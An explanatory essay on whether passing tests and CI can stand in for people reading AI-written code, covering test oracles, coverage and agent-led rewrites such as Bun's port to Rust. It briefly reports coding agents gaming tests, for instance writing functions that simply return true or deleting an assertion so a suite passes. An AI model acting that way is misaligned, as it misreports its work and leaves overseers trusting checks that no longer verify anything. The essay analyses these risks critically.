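# Automated tests and continuous integration as substitutes for human understanding of code

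## Tests, continuous integration and coding agents

An automated test is a short program that runs a piece of software and compares the result with an expected one. Programmers keep these tests with the software, and a continuous integration (CI) service runs them whenever someone proposes a change. On many teams, a colleague also read the new code before it was merged. AI models now write much of that code, faster than people can read it, and some experienced developers have begun to accept changes because the tests pass, without looking at the code.

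### One change, from edit to merge

Take a web shop that charges 5 euros for shipping and ships free from 50 euros upwards. In the programming language Python the rule fits in one small function:

```
def shipping_fee(total):
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The basic element of a test is the assertion, a statement that has to be true when the computer reaches it. The line `assert shipping_fee(20) == 5` calls the function with an order of 20 euros and reports a failure if the answer is anything other than 5. A unit test collects one or more assertions about a small part of the program. A book by engineers at Google gives a single class or method as the typical scope, which here means the one function:

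```
def test_shipping_fee():
    assert shipping_fee(20) == 5
    assert shipping_fee(80) == 0
```

An end-to-end test uses the whole shop the way a customer would. A script opens the site in a browser, puts a 20-euro book in the basket, goes to the checkout and checks that the total is 25. Suppose the checkout page passes amounts in cents. The function then receives 2000, which is more than 50, and the book ships free. The unit test still passes, because nothing is wrong with the function, but the end-to-end test fails. Such tests take more resources to run and maintain. Graves, in *Larger Testing*, a chapter of the same Google book, warns that they can become a drain on resources, but still counts them as a significant part of how the company limits its risks.

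A regression test guards against the return of an old fault. Suppose the first version of the function had `>` where it now has `>=`, so that a customer with an order of exactly 50 euros paid for shipping. Both assertions above pass on that version because neither uses 50 as an input. After the customer complains, a developer corrects the operator and adds `assert shipping_fee(50) == 0`, which stays permanently in the test suite, the collection of all the program's tests. Every older test gives some of the same protection. In *Self Testing Code*, Martin Fowler describes a suite as a "bug detector" that a team builds alongside its software and that goes off when somebody breaks something. His standard is high, since he says a passing run should leave the team confident that the code has no substantial defects.

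Now the shop wants to accept vouchers. A developer makes a branch, a line of work separate from everyone else's, edits the checkout to subtract the voucher before calling `shipping_fee`, adds a test and runs the suite on a laptop. They then open a pull request, which asks the team to take the branch into the shared code. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) describes a pull request on GitHub, the code-hosting site, as combining the branch and its diff (the lines added and removed) with a discussion and a merge button. The CI service fetches the branch onto a clean machine, builds the program and runs the whole suite, often with a linter, a tool that looks for suspicious or untidy code without running it. A team can make any failure block the merge.

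If everything passes, a colleague reads the diff. In this case, a good reader would question the subtraction. A customer with 55 euros of goods and a 10-euro voucher now pays for shipping, because the function receives 45. No test failed, since nobody had thought of this case and specified the result. The colleague asks whether the shop intended this, someone decides, and the developer adds an assertion for that decision and merges the change.

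### How writing overtook reading

A coding agent can do the developer's part of this. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model in a loop that reads and writes files, runs commands and tests, looks at the results, and continues until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. Given the voucher task, an agent would search for the checkout code, edit it, run the suite, read the failure messages and edit again. The agent uses the tests to guide its work, and people then take the same tests as evidence that the work is good.

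Development seems to have sped up because the model could run the code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the number of lines each of the company's engineers merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Anthropic's model Claude started running code instead of suggesting snippets for an engineer to copy. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines measure quantity, not quality. But more lines still mean more for someone to read, and Osmani (2026) writes in *The Code Nobody Reads* that "nobody reads eight times as much code carefully."

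The growth in agent-written code extends beyond AI companies. Agents created 17 million pull requests on GitHub in March 2026, according to the podcast AI & I, which interviewed the site's chief operating officer. Treude and Baltes cite figures from Faros AI, a vendor of developer analytics, which followed 22,000 developers and compared each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use. The median time that a pull request spent in review rose by 441.5%, and merges without any review rose by 31.3%. The second figure is less reliable than it looks because Faros counts reviews from pull-request records, which don't show when a developer has reviewed a change in a conversation with the agent.

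*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) estimates that writing and testing code make up roughly 25–35% of the work of software development. If that is right, even writing code instantly would save at most about a third of the total work, and all the code would still have to wait for review. A team in that position can hire more reviewers, slow the agents down, or review less of the code.

In *I don't write code anymore*, McCreary (2026), a programmer for 25 years, describes how he came to read less code. In late 2025 he still reviewed every line the AI wrote. Early in 2026 he wrote the tests himself and told the model to make them pass. By spring the model was writing the tests as well, and he reviewed both tests and code. By October AI wrote, tested and reviewed the code, and he barely looked at it. The tests had given him the confidence to stop reviewing the code closely, and he later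 stopped reviewing the tests too.

### The argument in five premises

People who defend this practice seldom write their reasoning out in full. Spelled out, it says that a team may ship code that no person has read, so long as the checks pass, because:

1. People can write the intended behaviour down as executable checks.
2. Those checks catch the wrong programs that an agent is likely to write.
3. The agent cannot shape the verdict.
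4. Somebody notices whatever slips through, and undoes it cheaply.
5. Nobody needs anything else that reading used to provide.

Bouchery (2026), in *I No Longer Read My Agents' Code*, relies mostly on premise 1. On his projects, a person approves a specification, a statement of what the program should do. The agent then derives tests from it and writes the code last. Bouchery holds that the specification and its tests give him a better understanding than the code does of what the application must do. In one of his examples, a developer on his team had to change a port number and found it rather cumbersome to go through the specification for that. In doing so, the team discovered that two database addresses led to the same routing software and that only the port number separated writes from reads. Nobody had written this down. Bouchery's point is that going through the specification revealed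 it, but until then, no test derived from the specification could have protected that separation.

Premise 2 requires only that the suite catch the mistakes agents actually make. No suite rules out every wrong program. For example, a function that charges for shipping below 60 euros passes the shop's first two assertions. In April 2026 Robert C. Martin, author of the programming manual *Clean Code*, proposed that people stop reviewing AI-written code line by line and measure it instead, for instance by how much of it the tests run and how complicated its functions are. By July he had stopped reading his agents' code altogether, according to Kindel's *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief* (2026). Codeminer42's *Stop Reading AI Code. Start Measuring It. (A Rails Playbook.)* tried most of Martin's measures on a small web application. Its author liked the result but listed many problems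 that such measures miss, including security holes, slow database queries and faults that appear only when two requests arrive at the same moment.

The same author admits that most review consists of skimming a diff until it looks roughly right, which helps the case for not reading the code. Monperrus similarly thinks that people who review agents' work approve it because it looks correct and the tests pass. If so, automated checks should be compared with cursory review, since readers as careful as the one who caught the voucher problem may be rare.

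Premise 3 has no counterpart in that comparison. An agent that broke the rule for 50-euro orders could make the tests pass by deleting the one assertion that covers them. A human programmer could do this too, but anyone reading the diff would see the deleted line, so the premise becomes harder to secure once people stop reading. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, describes a similar problem early on at StrongDM, a company whose software manages access to other systems. Agents there took shortcuts such as writing a function that simply returns `true`, which is enough to pass a narrow test. The team responded by keeping many of its end-to-end checks outside the codebase. William Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, argues more generally that the checks must not come from the same place as the code. He writes the requirements and tries out the finished program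 himself.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) states premise 4 as "Corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." The sentence comes from a team at OpenAI that built a product of about a million lines without writing any by hand. The product was an internal beta with hundreds of users inside the company and some outside testers, and Lopopolo adds that the same policy would be irresponsible where changes arrive slowly. Osmani treats the premise as a variable. He thinks a team can stop reading code sooner when unread work is easy to check and the failures that checks miss are easy to undo. In the shop, an overcharged customer complains and gets 5 euros back. If a fault gives everyone free shipping instead, no customer has a reason to report it, and if the checkout leaks home addresses, no later correction can make them private again.

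Premise 5 has hardly any defenders as it stands. Monperrus lists the goals of code review as finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping a team aware of its own code, and argues that agents can serve all of them. He accepts that people want these benefits, and his argument is about who can provide them. He still expects teams to lose some of the informal talk through which they pass on unwritten knowledge. William Martin calls this loss real and says that teams will have to make up for it deliberately in some other way.

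The five premises need not all hold to the same degree. A mediocre test suite may be good enough when mistakes are very easy to undo, but if a mistake is permanent, the argument has to rest almost entirely on premises 2 and 3.

Kindel argues for the same conclusion more briefly, by comparing agents to compilers. Programmers once wrote the machine's own instructions. Then they came to trust compilers, the programs that translate readable code into those instructions, and now almost nobody inspects a compiler's output. He thinks agents are the same step again. A commenter under his post objected that a compiler's output is reproducible and an agent's is not. Osmani, who shares much of Kindel's outlook, agrees that nobody can certify an agent as people certified older code generators, because it does not reliably give the same answer twice. The objection seems right, so the conclusion still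 depends on the premises of the longer argument. Years of use on other people's programs are a reason to trust a compiler's next translation, but an agent's next change needs its own evidence.

### Strong and weak forms

The strong form of the argument is that no one needs to read any code, and the weak form is that people need to read only the risky changes. The StrongDM team holds the strong form, and its rules forbid humans to write or review code. Willison (2026), who had visited the team, remarked in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that security software was the last thing one would expect people to build this way. Bronsdon (2026) comes close to the strong form in *My Robot Army*. He no longer reads code and tells his readers to stop as well, but he exempts critical infrastructure and anything that could endanger lives. Kindel reads the code only when something seems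 wrong, and on Lopopolo's team people may review pull requests but don't have to.

Osmani holds the weak form of this view, that not every line needs a reader but every change needs some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it. So does the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which keeps human experts on security-sensitive code, among other things, according to *Running an AI-native engineering org* (Fung, 2026). Monperrus does too, despite what his title suggests, since he reserves human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. The weak form is easier to defend, but it requires a way to tell which changes are risky before anyone has read them, and Bouchery's port number would have been classed as safe.

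Treude and Baltes collected 50 blog posts, policies and announcements about agents and pull requests, nearly half of them from vendors. Fourteen described sorting review by risk, while only one proposed ending pull requests and human review altogether, which gives a rough idea of how the two forms compare in popularity. Some people reject both forms. *The AI Tarpit* (2026) accepts unread code in quick prototypes but maintains that most other code still needs a reader.

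Many of these sources have a commercial interest in AI coding. OpenAI and Anthropic earn part of their revenue from coding agents, Osmani discloses that he helps build a tool that writes code, and StrongDM's team publishes its own agent software. Bronsdon has consulted for a company that supplies him with models, and William Martin built a tool that checks AI-written code. They have also tried working this way, so their accounts are good evidence that a team can do it. They offer much less evidence about how often the unread code fails. Lopopolo counts lines and pull requests, but neither he nor McCarthy gives a defect rate.

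## What a passing test shows and what it leaves open

Around 1970, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence!" This bears on premise 1, that people can write the intended behaviour down as executable checks, because an ordinary test checks only the inputs somebody thought to include.

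A function that decides whether a year is a leap year is small enough to show the difficulty:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

def test_is_leap():
    assert not is_leap(2023)
    assert is_leap(2024)
    assert is_leap(2000)
```

The `%` operator gives the remainder of a division, so the function returns true for every year divisible by 4. All three assertions pass, but the function is wrong. In the Gregorian calendar, a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, so 1900 was not a leap year, yet `is_leap(1900)` returns true. Whoever chose 2000 as a test case may have had the century rule in mind, but 2000 is divisible by 400, so the wrong function still gives the right answer.

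More tests of the same sort would not help much. The function is correct for every year from 1901 to 2099, so a suite that tested all 199 would still pass. The function is wrong for three years in each 400-year cycle, so a test of 100 randomly chosen years would miss the fault nearly half the time (0.9925^100 ≈ 0.47).

Infinitely many wrong programs pass any finite set of tests that a correct program passes. For example, if you take a correct leap-year function and add a line that returns false for 3172, which is a leap year, the function still passes every test that doesn't use 3172. You could do the same with any other untested year, and there are infinitely many of those. Hardly anyone would write most of these programs, so premise 2 covers only likely mistakes, such as checking only whether the year is divisible by 4.

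Someone who adds `assert not is_leap(1900)` knows a fact about the calendar that appears neither in the function nor in the three tests. They may have looked it up or heard it from a user. A reader who knows the rule can see from the function that the exception is missing, while a tester who can't see the code has to think to try a year that exposes the error. But reading the function won't reveal the omission to a reader who believes that every fourth year is a leap year.

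Dijkstra presented the remark as a corollary of an argument about hardware. His university had a machine with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which, so all of them had to be right. Anyone who treats the circuit as a black box can test only a sample and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that people have to take the internal structure into account, in programs as in circuits. He added that this becomes more pressing as programs grow, because if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with a probability of roughly p^N. For a thousand components at 99.9% each, that is about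 37%.

So the famous remark is part of an argument for examining a program's code. It leaves open whether a person or a machine should do this, since a machine-checked proof over all inputs also works from the code.

Hillel Wayne discusses an exception in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If a function has finitely many possible inputs, testing all of them proves it correct. A team could similarly show that a date function works for any date within 10,000 years of today. A laptop can run `is_leap` on those 20,000 years in a moment, but the team would also need the right answer for each year to check the results against.

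### Where the right answer comes from

A test oracle is whatever decides if a program's output is right. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), define the oracle problem as the challenge of telling a program's correct behaviour on a given input from incorrect behaviour. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker had described as "non-testable" a class of programs that people wouldn't need if they already knew the answer. A simulation of next week's weather is one example. Barr and colleagues found that researchers had made large advances in generating test inputs automatically, but that these advances didn't help to decide whether the resulting outputs were right.

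Their survey compares an oracle D with a "ground truth" G, an imaginary oracle that is always right. D is sound if everything it accepts is correct, or D(a) ⇒ G(a). It is complete if it accepts everything that is correct, or G(a) ⇒ D(a). In general an oracle can't be both. An unsound oracle produces what Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, calls a miss, and an incomplete one produces a false alarm. Somebody loses an afternoon to a false alarm, but a miss reaches customers if the team ships whenever the tests pass.

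The obvious oracle is a written specification, such as the calendar rule, from which anyone can work out the expected answer for any year. But according to Barr and colleagues, most testers in industry have no formal specification, and those that exist go out of date quickly. Specifications also leave things out. The web shop's specification, "Free shipping from 50 euros", did not settle whether the order had to reach 50 euros before or after the voucher was deducted.

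A second implementation can stand in for the specification. Python includes its own leap-year function, so a test can compare it with the function being tested over 20,000 years and list the disagreements. The comparison misses any mistake that both programs share, and it misleads if the second program is the faulty one. Excel, for instance, wrongly accepts 29 February 1900 as a date because Microsoft copied the mistake from an older spreadsheet for compatibility. Regression testing applies the same idea, using the program's previous version as the oracle, and a rewritten program can likewise be compared with the one it replaces.

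Sometimes nobody knows what any single output should be, but people know how several outputs should relate. Checking such a relation is called metamorphic testing. The survey's example is the exponential function, for which e^a · e^(−a) = 1. A tester who doesn't know e^0.3 can run the program on 0.3 and −0.3 and check that the product of the two outputs is 1, allowing for rounding. The method also works outside arithmetic. For example, a search for pages containing either of two words should find at least as many as a search for one of them.

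Relations of this kind rule out some wrong programs but not others. A program that computes 2^a by mistake still satisfies the exponential relation. For leap years, a tester might require the same answer for any two years that lie 400 years apart, but a function that only checks divisibility by 4 would pass. Counting leap years would expose the error, because 400 consecutive years should contain 97 and the faulty function finds 100. Here too, choosing the useful relation takes someone who knows the calendar. Barr and colleagues report that people usually infer these relations by inspecting the program's code. A team that no longer reads code would have to leave that to its agents or find its relations elsewhere.

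Recognizing a crash as a failure takes hardly any knowledge of what the program is for, since almost no program should crash. A tool can therefore use crashes as an oracle across millions of inputs. This oracle doesn't catch the bug in `is_leap(1900)`, which returns the wrong answer without crashing.

The remaining option is for a person to judge the output. People bring expectations and knowledge of the field that nobody has formalised, but they are slow, and they are less dependable when a tool proposes the checks and they only approve them. Daikon, for example, records values while a program runs and proposes properties that held on every run, such as a total never being negative. Some of these properties hold only because of the chosen inputs, so a person has to decide which are correct. Barr and colleagues cite a study by Staats and colleagues that found misclassifications for half of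 the incorrect properties Daikon had inferred from a set of Java programs. Approving tests that an agent has drafted is a similar task, so this result is a reason not to assume that people do it well.

### When a set of tests would prove a program correct

Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) proved in *Toward a theory of test data selection* that testing can show the absence of errors under certain conditions. The conditions apply to the criterion used to choose tests, such as "take one year that is divisible by 4 and one that is not". A criterion is valid if, whenever the program has a fault, at least one test set that meets the criterion exposes it. A criterion is reliable if the test sets that meet it either all pass or all fail. If a criterion is both valid and reliable, and one test set that meets it passes, the program is correct.

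The proof is by contradiction. If the program were faulty, then by validity at least one test set meeting the criterion would fail, and by reliability all of them would. Since one of them passed, the program is correct.

For `is_leap`, the criterion above is valid because it allows 1900, on which the function fails, but it isn't reliable because it also allows a test using only 2024, which passes. "Take any years from 1901 to 2099" is reliable but not valid, because every choice passes. A criterion with both properties takes one year from each of four groups: years not divisible by 4, years divisible by 4 but not by 100, years divisible by 100 but not by 400, and years divisible by 400. The function fails on every such set because each contains a year like 1900.

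Four tests are enough only if the program treats all years in a group alike, and the version with the extra line for 3172 does not. Someone or something has to examine the code to find out whether a program does, as Dijkstra had also concluded. A criterion that is reliable for one version of a program may also stop being reliable after the next edit. The only criterion that is valid and reliable for every program is to test every input, and no algorithm can find a suitable smaller one for an arbitrary program. Goodenough and Gerhart acknowledged that the theorem is useful in practice only if people can show that a test is reliable, and they gave examples in which even running every statement or every path through a program was not enough.

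### What a failing test shows

Tests can reveal bugs, as Dijkstra said, but a failure doesn't show where the bug is. The fault may be in the program, the test, or the environment they ran in. If a colleague who doesn't know the century rule writes `assert is_leap(1900)`, a correct function fails the test. If the shop raises its threshold for free shipping from 50 to 60 euros, the old assertion about 50-euro orders should fail, and an agent that changes the program to make it pass undoes the shop's decision. A test that uses a voucher expiring on 31 December passes all year and fails on New Year's Day, although nobody has changed the code.

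People who run regression tests assume that the same code in the same configuration always gives the same result, according to *De-Flake Your Tests*, Ziftci and Cavalcanti's study of tests at Google. A flaky test breaks this assumption by both passing and failing on the same code. In 2016 Google reported on its testing blog that about 1.5% of all its test runs gave a flaky result. The following year it counted around 63,000 tests with at least one flaky run in a week, less than 2% of its tests.

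Even these small percentages matter, because Google requires all of a project's tests to pass before a change goes in. If flaky results were spread evenly, a project with 100 tests would have at least one flaky result in about 78% of its full runs. In practice they cluster, and Google found that larger tests were more likely to be flaky. Unfortunately, only a large end-to-end test could catch the shop's confusion of cents and euros.

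When a test fails intermittently, teams usually run it again. This is often reasonable, since the cause may be a slow network. But if two orders that arrive at the same instant sometimes overwrite each other, a test for this will also fail only sometimes, and a team that reruns it until it passes discards evidence of a real fault.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

The leap-year rule is written down, so anyone who doubts the function can look it up. Castle and Rubeck (2026), in *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches*, deal with rules that a team hasn't yet put into words. In their work on a business system where experts corrected wrong outputs, they noticed that an agent's repair could follow its instructions, match the local style, pass the tests and still break a rule that every expert took for granted, and that the experts could recognise the bad repair before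 anyone could state the rule.

Their public demonstration recommends cat breeds. An owner with an allergy wants a large, fluffy, affectionate cat. The simplest program ranks breeds by how well they match these wishes and picks a Persian, which passes a test that the cat is large, fluffy and affectionate. Given the invented data, the right answer is a Siberian, but the program lacks a rule to exclude breeds unsuitable for the owner's allergy before ranking the rest.

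Castle and Rubeck had a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, build the program from that strategy. They then gave the program 14 further cases, one at a time, after deciding the correct answers beforehand. Eight exposed a missing or mistaken rule. In one, nobody knew whether the owner had an allergy, and the program recommended a cat when it should have passed the case to a person.

They then compared three ways of producing the final program, and all three versions passed all eight of those cases. On 21 cases that the model had never seen, the version built from the original strategy and the raw examples got 14 right, the version the model had repaired case by case got 16, and a new version built from the written rules that came out of the repairs got 17. In a separate run, the model received a complete specification at the start and passed all 20 visible cases and all 21 hidden ones.

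The experiment tested one model on a made-up application, with a single run for each method, so the written rules may have beaten the raw examples by luck, although an earlier run under a looser procedure gave the same ranking. The gap between visible and hidden cases is harder to dismiss. When the rules were still incomplete, programs that passed every visible case got between a fifth and a third of the hidden ones wrong. Premise 1 held in the run with the complete specification, but somebody had already found the rules for that run.

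People can find them without reading code. The experts in the business system did so by correcting outputs on a screen, and William Martin has the same kind of chance because he tries out the finished program himself. But a person who judges outputs can only object to cases that have come up. In the web shop, by contrast, the colleague who read the subtraction in the code asked about the 55-euro order before any customer had placed one.

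## Rewriting a program that already exists

A team that rewrites a working program in another language already has most of the rules it needs. By default, the new program should do whatever the old one does with the same input, so premise 1 is easier to satisfy here than almost anywhere else. During 2026 several teams gave such rewrites to coding agents and described in some detail how it went.

Developers were traditionally advised not to rewrite an existing program from scratch. Willison recalls Joel Spolsky's warning from 2000 never to do it, and he thinks coding agents change the tradeoffs. Spolsky argued that ugly old code is full of bug fixes, many made after a user ran into trouble, and that a rewrite throws them away. A team can keep those fixes if it can detect when one is missing.

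### Comparing the old version with the new

Differential testing compares two programs' outputs on the same inputs, as in the leap-year example. Suppose the web shop moves its checkout from Python to Rust. The checkout also awards one loyalty point for every 10 euros, rounded to the nearest whole point. In outline, the comparison looks like this:

```
for order in recorded_orders:
    old = old_checkout(order)
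    new = new_checkout(order)
    if old != new:
        report(order, old, new)
```

The team first needs inputs, such as 10,000 real orders from last month. It gives each checkout an identical copy of the database and stops both from charging cards or sending emails, since these customers have already paid. Both versions then process every order. Before comparing the results, the team removes differences that don't matter, such as timestamps and randomly generated order numbers.

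Say a 35-euro order earns 4 points in both versions, but a 25-euro order earns 2 points in the old one and 3 in the new one. The agent receives that order with both results and looks for the cause. Python's `round` rounds 2.5 to the nearest even number, 2, while Rust's rounds it up to 3. The agent changes the new code to match the old, and nobody at the shop needs to know how the old program rounded halves. All 10,000 orders then run again in case the change broke something else, and the agent moves on to the next disagreement.

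The old program supplies the expected answers, so a team can compare as many cases as it has computing time for. Even if the two versions agree on 10,000 randomly chosen orders, the team can be only 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about 3 orders in 10,000 (0.9997^10,000 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a shop with 1,000 orders a day would get one wrong about every three days. The estimate applies only to orders like those in the sample, and orders from June may never run the code for the Christmas discount.

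Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the interface through which customers' programs reach Claude. Anthropic used the existing Python version to verify the Rust one, and teams of Claude agents tracked down and fixed the differences. The company didn't think a test suite would be enough, because users of a live system often rely on quirks that no test covers. Claude wrote a first version of the core code in about a week. Months of verification followed, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026), and the new version cut processor use by 70%.

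### Bun, from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript outside the browser and includes a package manager, a test runner and other tools. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. By 2026 people were downloading Bun over 22 million times a month, and Sumner was tired of worrying about its crashes and memory leaks. Many of them came from code that released memory too early, twice or never. Rust's compiler rejects much of this code, and the language releases most memory automatically.

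*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, which had 535,496 lines of Zig not counting comments, into Rust in 11 days in May. Sumner was the only engineer supervising the work, and estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. The AI usage would have cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model that the company had not yet released.

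Bun's tests suited the job unusually well. The team had written them in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they tested Bun from the outside, as a user's program would, and ran on either version. The Linux suite had 60,624 tests, and one run checked about 1.39 million assertions. Sumner relied mostly on the expected results stored in these tests, whereas Anthropic compared its API directly with the old version.

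He chose a literal translation that kept the structure of the old code. After a three-hour discussion of how Zig's patterns correspond to Rust's, Claude wrote a porting guide, and the agents tested it on three of the 1,448 files before translating the rest. At first nothing ran, and the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. About 64 Claudes, working in four copies of the code, used these errors as a task list. For each batch of errors, one agent wrote a fix, two others looked for mistakes in it, and a fourth applied their corrections.

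Once Bun could start, the system worked through failing tests instead of compiler errors. It ran about 100 randomly chosen test files at a time, divided them by folder among the four copies, and saved the error messages from each failure. Again one agent proposed a fix, two reviewed it and one applied the corrections. Two days after the first run on the CI service, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version when every test passed on every platform, after checking by hand that the tests were really running. He reports that the agents did not skip or delete any tests.

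The change added just over a million lines. Sumner read the porting guide and the agents' output, compared a lot of the Rust with the original Zig, and checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies. When he saw a recurring mistake, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code. Agents did most of the reading, and they caught errors that the compiler had let through, including one where Bun would have released the same piece of memory twice.

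By the time Sumner published his account in July, the team had fixed all 19 known regressions, which were things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig code carried out a necessary step inside an assertion. The compiler keeps the Rust equivalent, `debug_assert!`, in the debugging version but removes it from the version that users get, so the step was removed too. Some web projects then stopped updating properly while their developers edited them. Tests on the debugging version could not have found this, and someone comparing the two lines could have found it only by knowing this detail of Rust. A more visible regression turned the package name "oxfmt" into "oxfmtr" in a menu.

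Nineteen known regressions are few for a program of this size, and the new version also fixed 128 bugs present in the last Zig release. Bun's own release of the Rust version was still a preview in July, but Anthropic had been shipping it inside Claude Code since 17 June. Willison found the unreleased version number in his own copy. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the switch.

### The Copilot runtime and a C compiler

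GitHub's Copilot runtime manages sessions, tools and calls to AI models for the company's coding assistant. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes how it was rewritten as 800,000 lines of Rust, which Toub says GitHub couldn't have afforded before agents. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) summarises his account. The rewrite took about 14.5 weeks and roughly $120,000 in AI usage. Toub led the work, while teammates reviewed it and built the parts that let other software use the new runtime.

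Sumner replaced all of Bun at once. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), GitHub instead replaced its runtime piece by piece in 128 pull requests and kept shipping releases throughout. The old TypeScript and the new Rust could call each other, so each new piece could go into use while the old code handled the rest. If something then breaks, engineers can check the newest piece first. The pull requests were still large, averaging more than 6,000 lines, and Jovanović notes that no human read all 800,000 lines.

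A Microsoft team moved Copilot Cowork from Python to Rust while customers were using it. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (2026) says that automated checks and reviewing agents examined every change on the project, while engineers concentrated on the riskier changes and on cases where the checks or reviewers disagreed.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026), Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how 16 agents wrote a C compiler from scratch, without internet access, rather than translating an existing one. After two weeks and just under $20,000, they had 100,000 lines of Rust that could compile the Linux 6.9 kernel for three families of processor. Compilers suit this approach because good ones already exist, so anyone can compile a C program with GCC, a long-established compiler, and find out how the program should behave.

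In the earlier stages Carlini's agents worked on compiler test suites, where each agent could pick a different failing test. Compiling the kernel was a single huge task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' work. Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. A script chose most of the kernel's files at random and compiled them with GCC, and compiled only the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the script could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again.

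If one file out of 1,024 is at fault and each round rules out half of the remaining files, ten rounds are enough to find it. The agents could now work on different bugs in different files at the same time. But some pairs of files worked separately and failed together, and Carlini needed another technique to find them.

Carlini concludes that the checks have to be nearly perfect, since otherwise "Claude will solve the wrong problem." The finished compiler passed 99% of most compiler test suites, but it still couldn't build every project. Towards the end, the agents often broke existing functions when they added new ones, until he set up a CI service and enforced its checks more strictly.

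### Quirks, copied faults and speed

These programs all had a reference that a machine could consult easily and often. sysdesign-wiki's *AI-assisted codebase rewrite* reports a similar case, in which one engineer and an agent rebuilt most of the web framework Next.js in about a week. According to the original account, the approach has four preconditions, including a well-specified target, and works much less well if any is missing.

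Many older systems lack automated tests. Arie van Deursen, in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, quotes a Microsoft job advertisement with the goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code." He admires the ambition but finds it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a system of several million lines in months. Bun's port beat the advertised pace, at nearly 50,000 lines a day, but the program had half a million lines and more than a million assertions to check it. For a payroll system with few tests, a team would have to compare the old and new versions directly and think of inputs for the cases that matter, such as an employee who changes tax status in the middle of a year. If nobody remembers that the old program handles this case specially, the comparison may never include it.

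The agents can also copy the original's faults, which a comparison of the two programs then misses. Bun keeps long filenames in a list that grows block by block. The original Zig code had an off-by-one error that could take effect only after about 8.4 million filenames. The agents copied the error and also left in a temporary value that made each block much smaller. This lowered the limit to 270,272 filenames, and Bun crashed when real projects reached it. Every test had passed before and after the port.

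Sometimes the new version should behave differently from the old one. One of Bun's tests gave it a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and required an error message, because the old version would run out of memory at that depth. The Rust version needed less memory and read the file successfully, so the test failed. An agent told to match the old program exactly would have had to make the new one worse. The 128 bugs the port fixed were also differences from the old program, and somebody has to decide which differences to keep.

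Comparing outputs also does not measure speed. Carlini's compiler produces working programs, but even its best output runs less efficiently than GCC's with all optimisations switched off. The other teams measured performance separately and got better results. Sumner found Bun 2–5% faster on most of the workloads he tried, and in GitHub's benchmarks the Copilot runtime was three to six times as fast when run as a separate process. Slowness is at least easy to detect in a rewrite, because the old version provides a baseline.

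Whether people can still understand a program after a rewrite seems to depend on how closely the new code follows the original. Sumner says that anyone who understood Bun's Zig code can understand the Rust, and the samples he prints match almost line by line. His team's knowledge of the program therefore still applied after a million lines had changed, but they had that knowledge because people had written the old code and worked on it for years. Carlini judges his compiler's code reasonable but nowhere near what an expert would write. No human had written an earlier version, so anyone who wants to change the compiler must first learn how it works.

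### Adding something new

The old version is a much less useful reference once a program has to do something new. When the shop adds vouchers, the team can still check the old behaviour by running last month's orders through both versions of the checkout. None of those orders used a voucher, so the totals should match, and any difference is probably a mistake. But the old checkout has never accepted vouchers, so the team can't use it to check how they should affect free shipping.

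Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and the language Swift, reviewed Carlini's compiler and reached a related conclusion. In Willison's summary, rewriting and translating programs is becoming work for AI, while design and stewardship matter more. Most development consists of changes like the voucher, where somebody has to decide what the right answer is before a test can check it. The success of these rewrites is therefore weak evidence that a team can stop reading the code for new features, even when the same agents write it and the same test suite passes.

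## Coverage, mutation score and the strength of a test suite

Premise 2 is that a team's checks catch the wrong programs an agent is likely to write. Bun's tests made more than a million assertions, but the number of assertions is a poor guide to a test suite's strength. A thousand tests of the web shop's shipping fee check little if every one uses an order above 100 euros. A team that no longer reads code needs a better measure. Programmers mostly use either coverage, which is the share of a program that the tests run, or the mutation score, which is the share of deliberately planted faults that the tests detect.

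### What coverage counts

Statement coverage is the fraction of a program's executable statements that run during the tests. The shop's rule shows its main weakness if we write the function slightly differently:

```
def shipping_fee(total):
    fee = 5
    if total >= 50:
        fee = 0
    return fee
```

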